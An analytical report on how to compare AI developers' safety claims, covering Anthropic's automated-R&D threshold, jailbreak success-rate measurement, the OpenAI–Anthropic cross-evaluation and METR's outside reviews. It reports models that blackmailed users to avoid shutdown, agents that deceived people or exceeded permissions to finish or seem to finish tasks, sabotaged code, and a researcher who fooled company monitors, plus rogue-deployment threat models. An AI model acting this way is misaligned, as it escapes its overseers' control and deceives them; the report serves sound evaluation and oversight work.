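In November 2026, Anthropic stated in its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it had met its threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the successive versions. On 2 November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it wrote that it had determined that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

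One day before the second filing, Anthropic had dated a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 in which it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner argues that both statements can be true, because the card assesses one model and the prospectus is about where the company's research is heading. The August risk report is compatible with the prospectus as well. There, Anthropic wrote that leading indicators showed an acceleration of less than a factor of two, which leaves room for a larger one later. (It is less clear that the August assessment was right: METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold.)

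Anthropic's policy allows a determination of this kind because it applies if the company does "observe or expect" the doubling. Including expectations makes sense because benchmark scores arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waited for the scores to prove a doubling could be months late in adding safeguards.

The drawback is that outsiders have little to test. According to Zinner, Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Showing that today's progress is below double the baseline does not contradict the company. A critic would need a rival forecast or a reason to think that Anthropic's is badly founded. If the doubling never comes, Anthropic's forecast will have been wrong, but it will still be true that in November the company expected one. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's wordings require the acceleration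 to have happened, so evidence that it hasn't would contradict a claim that either threshold had been met.

The difference between a model and a trend also affects what Anthropic has to do. Its policy requires a full outside review whenever a risk report covers "highly capable" models and omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Anthropic defines a highly capable model as one that it concludes "crosses the threshold for automated AI R&D". If the company has crossed the threshold because of models it expects to build, but its newest released model has not crossed it, it is unclear whether the requirement applies to any model it has today. Anthropic could clarify this by naming the models its determination covers.

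### OpenAI's measure of research tasks

Eight days after Anthropic's statement, OpenAI published a different kind of evidence in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). It estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

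The share of certain tasks that OpenAI's agents can finish doubled in seven months, but Anthropic's threshold refers to a doubling in how fast models improve. The share could rise while progress slowed, for example if OpenAI ran short of computing power. It also cannot double again, because it is already 92%.

A bridge between the two would need at least three parts:

1. **From tasks to time.** How much of researchers' working time do the completed tasks save?
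2. **From time to research.** How much more research do people produce with the time they save?
3. **From research to progress.** How much faster do models improve as a result?

For the first two parts, suppose that tasks of two to four hours take up half of researchers' time, that the tasks they hand over are typical, and that a task the agent completes takes none of their time. Agents then save researchers 0.5 × 46% = 23% of their time. The same research takes 77% as long, so researchers can produce 1 / 0.77 = 1.3 times as much. If all their work consisted of such tasks, they could produce 1 / 0.54 = 1.85 times as much.

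Each assumption is open to dispute. Researchers probably give an agent the tasks they expect it to manage, so its success rate on the rest may be lower. They also have to spend time checking its work. But agents can also take on tasks nobody would otherwise have attempted, such as running hundreds of extra experiments. This could raise output well above 1.85 times, and the share of completed tasks would not show it.

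The third part is at least as uncertain. Extra research output speeds up progress less than proportionally if experiments must wait for computing power. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that surveyed staff estimated they were about four times as productive as they would be without AI. The company estimated that this less than doubled the overall rate of progress, and that doubling it through productivity alone would take a gain roughly ten times as large. On that estimate, a 1.85-fold increase in output would fall far short of doubling the rate of progress.

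Even then, OpenAI's figure would not contradict Anthropic's statement, because the figure describes OpenAI's own agents in October and the statement concerns Anthropic's future models. Using one as evidence against the other would also require showing that the two companies' systems help researchers about equally, and that these systems will not improve enough to produce the doubling Anthropic expects.

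The companies' own records could provide a better way to translate between the thresholds. If OpenAI published the share of tasks its agents complete, its use of computing power and its models' index scores for the same months, outsiders could estimate how much faster its models improve when agents do more of the work. Anthropic could publish the same data with its forecast, so that both companies' claims would be about the same quantities.

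## Comparing test results from different developers

Two developers can report a result under the same name but measure different things. One common result in safety testing is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which testers get a model to comply. Developers often count successes differently, so a rate of 5% from developer A and 60% from developer B don't necessarily show that A's model is safer.

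Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations someone built. In this sense, two developers who each call their own model the safest can both be right if they use different evaluations.

*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends reading safety evaluations as biologists read papers, by asking what the researchers measured and what claims that supports. For example, finding less of a protein in treated cells doesn't by itself show that the treatment suppresses the protein's production, because the cells might be making as much as before and breaking it down faster.

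### What a success rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate, like a survival rate in a medical trial. If 65% of patients survive for two years on a new treatment and 40% survive for three years on the standard one, those figures don't show which treatment is better, however many patients took part.

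They give two conditions that together are enough to make success rates comparable:

- **Conceptual coherence.** The two rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare.
- **Measurement validity.** Each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity.

To define an attack success rate, testers have to state which responses count as harmful, which requests the test is meant to represent, what resources and information the attacker has, and how they combine several attempts into one result. The name is misleading because the rate is usually the share of requests that succeed, not the share of attacks. If testers make 100 attempts at one request and one works, 1% of the attacks succeeded, but the request counts as a success.

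One comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues examine comes from a study that tested its own attack against a leading rival on the same model. The study reported success rates of 89% for its attack and 31% for the rival. But it used the most promising of 392 responses per request for its attack, and only one response per request for the rival. If each response has only a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 is 1 − 0.99³⁹² = 98%. The two figures are therefore not evidence that the new attack is better, though it may well be.

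Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how much repetition alone can achieve. They took 160 requests from a study comparing 17 attacks and sent each one unchanged 50 times to a model that the study had found to be among the safest. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The original study had reported 31% with a single response per request. Its best attack reached 88% in about 50 tries, and most of the others stayed below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues do not compare the 83% and the 88% directly, because they used a different grader, but the result makes it doubtful that most of the attacks were better than asking again.

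### One attempt and a hundred attempts

Suppose A publishes a success rate for one attempt per request and B publishes one for a hundred. If every request had the same chance p of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, the rate for n attempts would be:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Requests differ in how easily they succeed. The table compares two invented models, each tested on 100 requests. For model X, every request has a 5% chance of succeeding on each attempt. For model Y, 63 requests have an 8% chance on each attempt, and the other 37 never succeed.

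| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| Y | 5% | 36% | 63% |

The models have the same one-attempt rate, so no formula that uses only this rate can give the right hundred-attempt rate for both. If attempts are independent, the formula gives the highest possible hundred-attempt rate. The lowest is 5%, which would occur if five requests always succeeded and the other 95 never did. A's one-attempt rate of 5% is therefore compatible with almost any hundred-attempt rate.

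When two developers test the same model on the same requests with the same grader, allowing more attempts can only add successes. If developer B finds that at most 3% of requests succeed within a hundred attempts, then at most 3% succeed on the first, apart from chance variation. That finding would conflict with a claim by developer A that 5% succeed on the first attempt.

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, measured how much the number of attempts matters in practice. They tested 11 published attacks with the same limit on calls to the target model, meaning the number of responses an attacker can request from it. Against a small open-weight model, two of the attacks changed places:

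| Attack | Success within 5 calls | Success within 100 calls |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60.5% | 91.5% |
| Second | 43.5% | 96.0% |

The formula would give both attacks a success rate above 99.9% at 100 calls, with the first still slightly ahead. Any other formula that converted a higher rate at five calls into a higher rate at 100 would also get the order wrong. He and colleagues therefore want testers to publish the success rate at every number of calls up to the limit.

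Results also depend on the target model. One attack succeeded on at least 96% of requests against two of the five models in the main comparison and on none against another. The developer of that last model could truthfully report that it had resisted this attack completely, but readers would learn little about how it would do against the other ten attacks.

Attacks with the same limit on calls to the target can still differ in expense, because some use a second AI model to prepare their requests, and calls to that model also cost money. He et al. count these calls separately and find that no attack of this type needs the fewest calls of both kinds at every level of success. They use calls to the target as the main limit because testers can count them exactly, and because a real attacker who sends too many harmful requests may lose the account. The risk of losing an account is a good reason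 to limit calls to a model behind an API, but an attacker who has downloaded the weights has no account to lose. For such a model, a limit on computation is probably better, as in the simulated network test.

### Errors in the questions and the grading

Two developers can try to measure the same quantity and still fail to measure it. The 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues reused were supposed to break the usage rules of major AI companies. Ten of them concerned political activities, but on inspection, only one of those ten would clearly have led a model to break OpenAI's rules. Seven were borderline, and two were clearly harmless. The original study had reported that attacks in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time against two OpenAI models. Much of that rate may reflect models answering questions they were allowed to answer.

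A model may also have trained on the test questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 corrects its results on ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning with public and semi-private sets of questions. Anthropic had first published a chart of scores on the public test questions, then replaced it with scores on the semi-private set. It also corrected its description of the training data, which had included public test questions as well as the public training questions, so a score on the public test questions would have partly measured practice. Both charts showed "ARC-AGI-1 performance", so a reader comparing the first chart with a competitor's semi-private score could not have told from the name that the questions differed.

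Grading causes a subtler problem. Most testers use an automatic grader, often another AI model, to decide whether each response is harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models are equally unsafe and the grader is right about 80% of each model's responses, but it makes different kinds of mistake. For 100 responses from each model, their figures work out as follows:

| | Model A | Model B |
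|---|---|---|
| Responses that are really harmful | 50 | 50 |
| Harmful responses the grader catches | 38 | 45 |
| Harmless responses the grader flags by mistake | 8 | 15 |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

Model B looks much less safe than model A, but the difference is false, and a larger test would only make it look more certain. This can happen in practice. In one study, graders often marked a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful and rarely made that mistake with other models.

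If testers know the grader's error rates, they can correct for them:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For model A, the grader catches 38 of 50 harmful responses (76%) and flags 8 of 50 harmless ones (16%), so the true rate is (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5. For model B, the true rate is also (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5. The formula is a bridge principle between the two reports. To use it, testers need people to check a sample of each model's responses, because error rates measured on one model may not hold for another. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend publishing the grader's performance separately for each model and each kind of attack, which few studies do.

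### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their models so that the tests could run. OpenAI (2025) grouped its tests under four names:

| Name | What the tests examined | Main result |
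|---|---|---|
| Instruction hierarchy | Whether a model keeps to its built-in instructions when a user pushes against them | Claude models did about as well as o3 or slightly better |
| Jailbreaking | Whether a model resists attempts to obtain forbidden content | Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| Hallucination | Whether a model states false facts | Claude models refused up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more errors |
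| Scheming | Whether a model takes forbidden actions in simulated tasks and lies about them | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates |

Anthropic's tests covered cooperation with human misuse and also had categories such as "Spirituality & Gratitude", "Bizarre Behavior" and "Whistleblowing", which have no counterparts among OpenAI's four. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic found o3 better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4, and the other OpenAI models somewhat more concerning. So o3 did well on both Anthropic's tests and OpenAI's scheming tests. Because each company used its own tests, the two results together are better evidence about o3 than either alone, and readers can see this without translating one company's categories into the other's.

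The hallucination results depend heavily on what one counts. On a set of short factual questions, the Claude models often declined to answer, while OpenAI's models nearly always tried. OpenAI's models gave more correct answers and more false ones, and the ratio of correct to false answers was about the same for o3 and the Claude models. Here is an invented example with the same pattern:

| | Cautious model | Bold model |
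|---|---|---|
| Questions refused | 70 | 10 |
| Correct answers | 15 | 45 |
| False answers | 15 | 45 |
| False answers per question | 15% | 45% |
| False answers per answer given | 50% | 50% |

One developer could correctly report that its cautious model hallucinates a third as often as the other developer's bold one, while the other could correctly report that the two models are equally reliable when they answer. Which model is better depends on how much harm a false answer does compared with the good a correct one does. The cautious model is better if the harm is twice the good, for example, and the bold one is better if the harm is half the good. OpenAI ran these tests without web browsing, and reported that all the models do extremely well on such questions when they can browse. The results are therefore weak evidence of the error rate of a chatbot with a search tool.

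Grading was uneven in one of the jailbreaking tests. OpenAI used 60 questions, each in about 20 variations, and Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the responses, OpenAI's staff concluded that grading errors accounted for most of the gap. The grader recognised blunt refusals but often misjudged responses that redirected the user to something harmless, and this happened more with the Claude models. For example, when an attacker posing as a landlord asked how to hide discrimination against tenants, Opus 4 gave lawful screening criteria and told the landlord to follow fair housing law, but the grader marked the response as a failure.

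A response can be correctly graded as a failure even when the model did the right thing. In one test, the models had instructions to speak only in poems, and a simulated user then described a friend's severe allergic reaction. Every model dropped the poetry and gave plain medical advice. They all failed under the test's rules, though OpenAI regards their behaviour as a success for alignment.

The origin of the questions also affects the comparison. For one of the instruction tests, people had searched for conversations that defeated particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI then replayed those conversations to the Claude models. This probably favours Claude, since nobody had searched for its weaknesses in the same way. Similarly, OpenAI and Apollo Research developed most of the 13 simulated scheming tasks by looking for failures in OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, yet the two companies' models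 performed almost the same.

OpenAI ran each of these tasks 100 times and averaged the scheming rates across tasks. Very different patterns can produce the same average. A model that schemes in 65% of runs of one task and never in the other twelve averages 5%, as does a model that schemes in 5% of runs of every task. OpenAI therefore also published the number of tasks on which each model's rate was zero, below 5% and below 50%.

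Making a comparison fairer can make it less realistic. OpenAI's customers can give a model instructions in a "developer message", which has no equivalent for Claude. In a test of whether a model acting as a maths tutor would give away the answer, OpenAI left this message out of the main comparison. With the message included, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75. These scores are better for predicting how a tutor built on OpenAI's models would behave, although the main comparison tests the companies' models under more similar conditions.

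Neither company presented the results as a ranking. OpenAI wrote that it was "not aiming for exact, apples-to-apples comparisons", partly because each company knew its own models much better. According to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*, Anthropic called the science of alignment evaluations "new and far from mature".

One group can also test models from several companies. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) follows up earlier tests of this kind, in which models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. It presents case studies of leading models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data or coached whistleblowers. Case studies cannot show which company's model does these things most often. But a single genuine case refutes a claim that a model never does something, whatever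 test the developer used, if the claim covers the same model in the same conditions.

### Putting different tests on one scale

Developers often report results on different tests, so nobody can compare their models by looking for a shared score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed a statistical method for such cases. A benchmark is a standard test that many models take. The method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, both on the same scale, and predicts the model's score as:

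score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The score approaches 100% as capability rises and 0% as it falls. The slope α measures how quickly the score changes with capability, which depends on how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty.

Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 1.5, a hard one has a difficulty of 3, and both have a slope of 2. Developer A reports 88% on the easy benchmark, which implies a capability of about 2.5. Developer B reports 40% on the hard one, which implies a capability of about 2.8. B's model is therefore more capable, even though its score is less than half of A's. The formula also predicts that A's model would score 27% on the hard benchmark.

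Benchmark difficulties have to be estimated from models tested on several benchmarks. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out any model with results on three or fewer. They then used a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fitted all the scores together. If two groups of benchmarks had no models in common, there would be no way to tell from the scores which group was harder.

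The method's main assumption is that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false but argue that it is still useful. The method explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. Some of the errors were systematic. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that required interpreting images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Two models can therefore rank about equally on a scale that combines many benchmarks even though one is much better at the coding that a cyberattack requires.

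Problems in the underlying scores also affect the method's results. Some scores came from outside sources that had tested different models with different harnesses, and the formula has no term for the harness. The choice of benchmarks matters too, because splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding any information.

The zero and the unit of the scale are conventions, like those of a temperature scale. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one old benchmark at 0 and its slope at 1, which gives GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. The research group Epoch AI uses the same method for its public Epoch Capabilities Index, with different numbering. A score of 161 in an Anthropic system card can be compared directly with a score on the public index only if both use the same benchmarks and numbering. If only the numbering differs, arithmetic can convert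 one score into the other. If the benchmarks differ, the scores may measure different mixtures of abilities, which conversion cannot correct.

Ratios between rates of progress are less sensitive to how the scale is numbered. Doubling the size of every unit would halve both rates and leave their ratio unchanged. The ratio of 2.66 for Claude Mythos Preview therefore does not depend on the scale's zero or unit, though it could still change with the benchmarks. In simulations with moderate noise, Ho and colleagues' method detected a sudden doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, the method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, which is far too often for a detection alone to show that a developer has crossed a threshold.

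### When two exam scores are interchangeable

Psychologists who design exams hold tests to a much stricter standard than sharing a scale. A university that accepts two versions of an entrance exam needs to treat a score on one exactly like the corresponding score on the other. In 2000, the psychometricians Neil Dorans and Paul Holland listed five requirements for this. The table shows how they apply to AI benchmarks linked by Ho and colleagues' method.

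| Requirement | Meaning | Linked AI benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Same construct | Both tests measure the same ability | Not met: some measure coding, others mathematics or vision |
| Equal reliability | Chance affects scores on both tests equally | Usually not met: benchmarks differ greatly in length |
| Symmetry | Converting a score and converting it back gives the original | Met by the formula, but unreliable near 0% and 100% |
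| Equity | It makes no difference to test-takers which test they take | Not met: a model strong in coding does better on a coding benchmark |
| Same conversion for every group | The conversion is the same whichever group of test-takers it is based on | Doubtful: Claude and Gemini models depart from the predictions in different directions |

Symmetry resembles the requirement that a translation and its reverse undo each other. It is the easiest of the five requirements to satisfy, because any formula that always turns a higher score on one test into a higher score on the other can be reversed. The other four depend on the tests and the people or models that take them, so a better formula cannot satisfy them.

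Linked scores can still support weaker conclusions. A large gap in estimated capability is good evidence that one model is generally stronger, even if the benchmarks fail most of these requirements. It is harder to tell from linked scores whether a model has crossed a developer's threshold. Suppose a developer's framework requires safeguards once a model scores 50% on the developer's own test, and an outsider uses a different test to predict a score of 52%. If such predictions are often wrong by several points, this one is not enough to show that the model has crossed the threshold.

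Safety tests would probably be harder to link than capability tests. In the 2025 exercise, the Claude models did well at keeping to their instructions but less well at resisting jailbreaks, so a single safety score would have hidden a difference that matters to users. OpenAI and Anthropic could link their tests one behaviour at a time, but they would need results from many models on both companies' tests. The exercise included only six models, whereas Ho and colleagues' better predictions were for benchmarks with more than 25 scores.

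## Outside reviewers who dispute a developer's claim

Readers who compare developers' published results usually have to take them on trust, but outside reviewers can sometimes check the evidence. Reviewers can rebut a claim by giving reason to think it false, or undercut it by showing that its evidence does not support it. This distinction comes from the philosopher John Pollock.

Suppose a thermometer outside a kitchen window reads 25 degrees, and someone concludes that the air is at 25 degrees. A neighbour who has just measured 18 degrees in the shade rebuts this conclusion. Pointing out that the thermometer hangs in direct sunlight only undercuts it, because the reading is then poor evidence but the air may still be at 25 degrees. A good weather forecast could give someone reason to believe that it is.

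A reviewer who wants to rebut a safety claim needs a statement that conflicts with it, which requires either terms shared with the developer or a bridge principle connecting their vocabularies. Undercutting is easier in this respect because the reviewer can adopt all the developer's terms and argue only that the evidence doesn't support the claim.

### The February 2026 risk report

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic considered whether its models could automate research so thoroughly that progress in AI, weapons or other fields would become dangerously fast. It rated the risk of a catastrophe as "very low". Its argument was roughly:

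1. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model it considered, is not close to fully automating AI research.
2. AI research is an early proxy for research in other fields.
3. If a model is not close to fully automating research, the risk is low for now.
4. So the risk from Opus 4.6 and weaker models is very low.

Anthropic's tests no longer gave much support to line 1. On one internal set of research tasks, Anthropic needed a score below 0.6 to rule out that Opus 4.6 matched an entry-level researcher, and the model scored 0.613. On most tasks in another set, it scored at or near the maximum. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It reported that none of them thought the model was more than 50% likely to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better software and tools around it.

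METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its verdict. One of its main objections was that the survey's answer options were too coarse. The lowest probability that staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all sixteen had put the chance at 40%, which is not very low, they would all have chosen this answer and Anthropic would have reported the same result. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting staff enter any percentage.

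METR also doubted that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work, having run randomised trials on the productivity of programmers. It was especially sceptical of forecasts about how much better tools could improve a model that staff had barely used. It considered three other problems with the survey minor:

- Sixteen people is a small sample.
- The label on the most important table referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have encouraged low answers.
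- Five people at first gave an answer other than "unlikely", and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. It did not do the same with people whose answers implied less risk, so any changes of mind were likely to lower the apparent risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had only summaries of these exchanges.

METR thought line 2 was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it. It was uncertain about line 3, because AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it. For example, AI systems might write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people chose only the overall direction.

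Even so, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field. Without this outside evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. METR therefore undercut Anthropic's claim but did not rebut it. They used the same words in the same sense and reached the same conclusion, but disagreed about whether Anthropic had shown it.

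One of METR's objections came closer to a rebuttal. Its original review found that Anthropic had counted one of the five people it contacted as a no, although that person never directly answered the question. Anthropic replied that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR thought it would be more accurate to write that fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer. This rebuts the claim that all sixteen answered no, but Anthropic had written that none of them "believed" the model met the threshold, which could still be true. METR dropped the objection from an updated version of the review because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

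Critics without special access can also undercut a claim. Anthropic later reported that surveyed staff thought AI made them about four times as productive. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked what the survey question was and how long people had spent answering it. Critics can reasonably ask both questions about any survey without seeing the model.

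### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version, which METR read, was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two seemed "plausible". METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

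METR complained that Anthropic had understated the acceleration. The figure of 1.97 is consistent with the published claim, "not yet by a factor of 2", but a reader who sees that wording might reasonably imagine 1.3 or 1.5.

Anthropic's private caveat undercuts the public claim. If the company considered a factor above two plausible, its evidence supported "probably not yet by a factor of 2", not the unqualified public statement. Both sides used the same indicators and meant the same thing by a factor of two, so their claims could be compared without translation.

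METR also used Anthropic's vocabulary for its verdict on the threshold. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research. This weakened the claim that the models had not crossed the threshold but, again, did not contradict it, since both statements can be true.

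### How fast is "about twice"?

METR published its own estimate in November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on it and interviewed about 15 employees. The team also saw internal training metrics and benchmark scores for unreleased models, though Brinsa notes that the team neither requested nor received access to those models.

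Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks are those with clear goals and results that are easy to grade. A factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team. The published part of the evidence comes mostly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the result depends on how one analyses it:

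| Analysis | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 |
| Main analysis, allowing for errors in each model's score | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other assumptions about the difficulty of benchmark tasks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from other developers included | 1.4 |

METR thought most of the alternative assumptions about difficulty fit the data about as well as its own. The index alone therefore does not establish a doubling, and METR's judgement also relied on evidence it could not publish.

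The November estimate does not contradict Anthropic's August claim. The August report covered the period up to 15 July, while METR assessed October, and a factor of 1.9 is consistent with both "about twice" and "not yet by a factor of 2". To rebut the August claim, METR would have needed an estimate clearly above 2 for July.

It is harder to say whether the estimate put Anthropic over its own threshold, because METR and Anthropic used different baselines. METR compared progress with an earlier period. Anthropic's threshold also requires a doubling, but relative to the rate expected without significant help from AI. METR roughly estimated that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration by October. Suppose progress rose from 1 point a month to 2, and AI caused 0.8 of the extra point. Without AI, progress would have been 1.2 points a month, so the actual rate was 2 / 1.2 = 1.67 times the rate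 without AI. If AI's share stayed at 80%, progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the earlier rate to be double the rate without AI. An increase that large would not have surprised METR. The calculation assumes that AI contributed little to progress in the earlier period. If it contributed a lot, the true ratio is higher.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's Ajeya Cotra nonetheless concluded from the assessment and Anthropic's policy that the threshold looked as if it "has already been crossed". This would rebut a claim by Anthropic that it had not crossed the threshold. METR's central estimates of past progress are not enough to support Cotra's conclusion, but Anthropic's policy also counts expected progress, and METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Days later, Anthropic announced that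 it had met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models.

### One vocabulary for four companies

A reviewer can also set aside the developers' definitions and describe all their models in its own terms. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot in which METR did this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their written reasoning, along with private information about how it used and monitored the models.

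METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It divided the question into three parts, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the findings:

- **Means.** Agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, if progress was cheap to check. They were much worse at stealth and at tasks that required strategic judgement.
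- **Motive.** On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.
- **Opportunity.** The companies' monitoring caught many harmful actions but varied in quality. A METR researcher who worked inside Anthropic, playing the part of an AI model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. If the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

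METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

METR used one definition for all four companies, so nobody had to translate OpenAI's "Critical" into Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Level". If one company claimed that its agents could not start even a small rogue deployment, readers would know which of METR's findings to compare with that claim. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. If it keeps its definitions, readers can compare the two periods.

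A common vocabulary makes it possible to rank the companies, but METR did not publish a ranking and tried not to invite comparisons between them. Readers therefore cannot tell from the main conclusion whether all four companies' agents came equally close to a rogue deployment.

Comparing METR's findings with a company's own claims still requires an argument that links their terms. In August, Anthropic called severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to the company "very unlikely", while METR found that agents plausibly had a motive. To establish that these claims conflict, someone would have to show that the motive METR had in mind requires severe misalignment in Anthropic's sense. It might not, since an agent without such misalignment might start unauthorised copies of itself just to finish a difficult task.

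METR also has its own vocabulary, and another reviewer could define "rogue deployment" to include agents that staff had authorised but forgotten about, or measure progress on open-ended research instead of well-specified tasks. If that reviewer found no acceleration in open-ended research, the finding would not contradict METR's unless someone showed how progress on the two kinds of task is related. Reviewers who want to check each other's results need to estimate the same quantity for the same dates.

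### What the companies control

METR depends on the companies for evidence, and what they provide has varied. In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly from information that Anthropic supplied. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report.

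| METR's work in 2026 | Main evidence | What the companies could do |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the February report | The report, a private supplement and answers to questions | Redact or veto; Anthropic did neither |
| Frontier Risk Report | Internal models and private information | Redact their own information or withdraw silently, but not veto the publication |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's information and a few tests over ten working days | Review and edit the text, which METR then approved |
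| Misalignment section of the August report | Anthropic's internal version | Redact or veto; Anthropic did neither |
| November assessment | Internal data and interviews | Redact non-public information |

Letting companies veto reviews can mislead readers even if every published review is honest. If METR wrote ten reviews, six favourable and four critical, and companies vetoed two of the critical ones, readers would see six favourable reviews out of eight, or 75%, when the true share was 60%. Anthropic did not veto METR's criticism of its February report, which counts in its favour. A company's silent withdrawal is harder to judge because readers would not learn of it.

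Redactions had the largest effect on the November assessment. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but it says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers speed up. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. The redactions also make METR's estimate hard to challenge, because critics can question the index but not the unpublished evidence that led METR to settle on a factor of about two.

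The companies have given METR access to models and tokens to run them, as METR acknowledges on its website. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR admitted that the need for good relations with the companies affected the pilot's design and some of METR's judgements, including how hard it pushed back on redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment.

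A review can also miss a problem that the developer has not noticed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one that Anthropic disclosed in August. Filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run for eleven months, until April 2026, on the platforms where contractors rated Anthropic's models. Anthropic's February report had not considered those platforms as a source of risk, and the company has since raised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low. METR's review of that report did not cover the sections on biological weapons. Even if it had, a reviewer who checked only whether the stated evidence supported the conclusion could easily have missed this omission.

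The case for relying on outside reviews is strongest when reviewers undercut a claim and publish their reasons. Readers don't have to trust METR to see that "below 50%" is too coarse to establish "very low". Reviewers with access can also find errors that no reader of the published report could, such as the missing survey answer. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but rejected its argument, which is some evidence that METR was not simply trying to please or embarrass the company.

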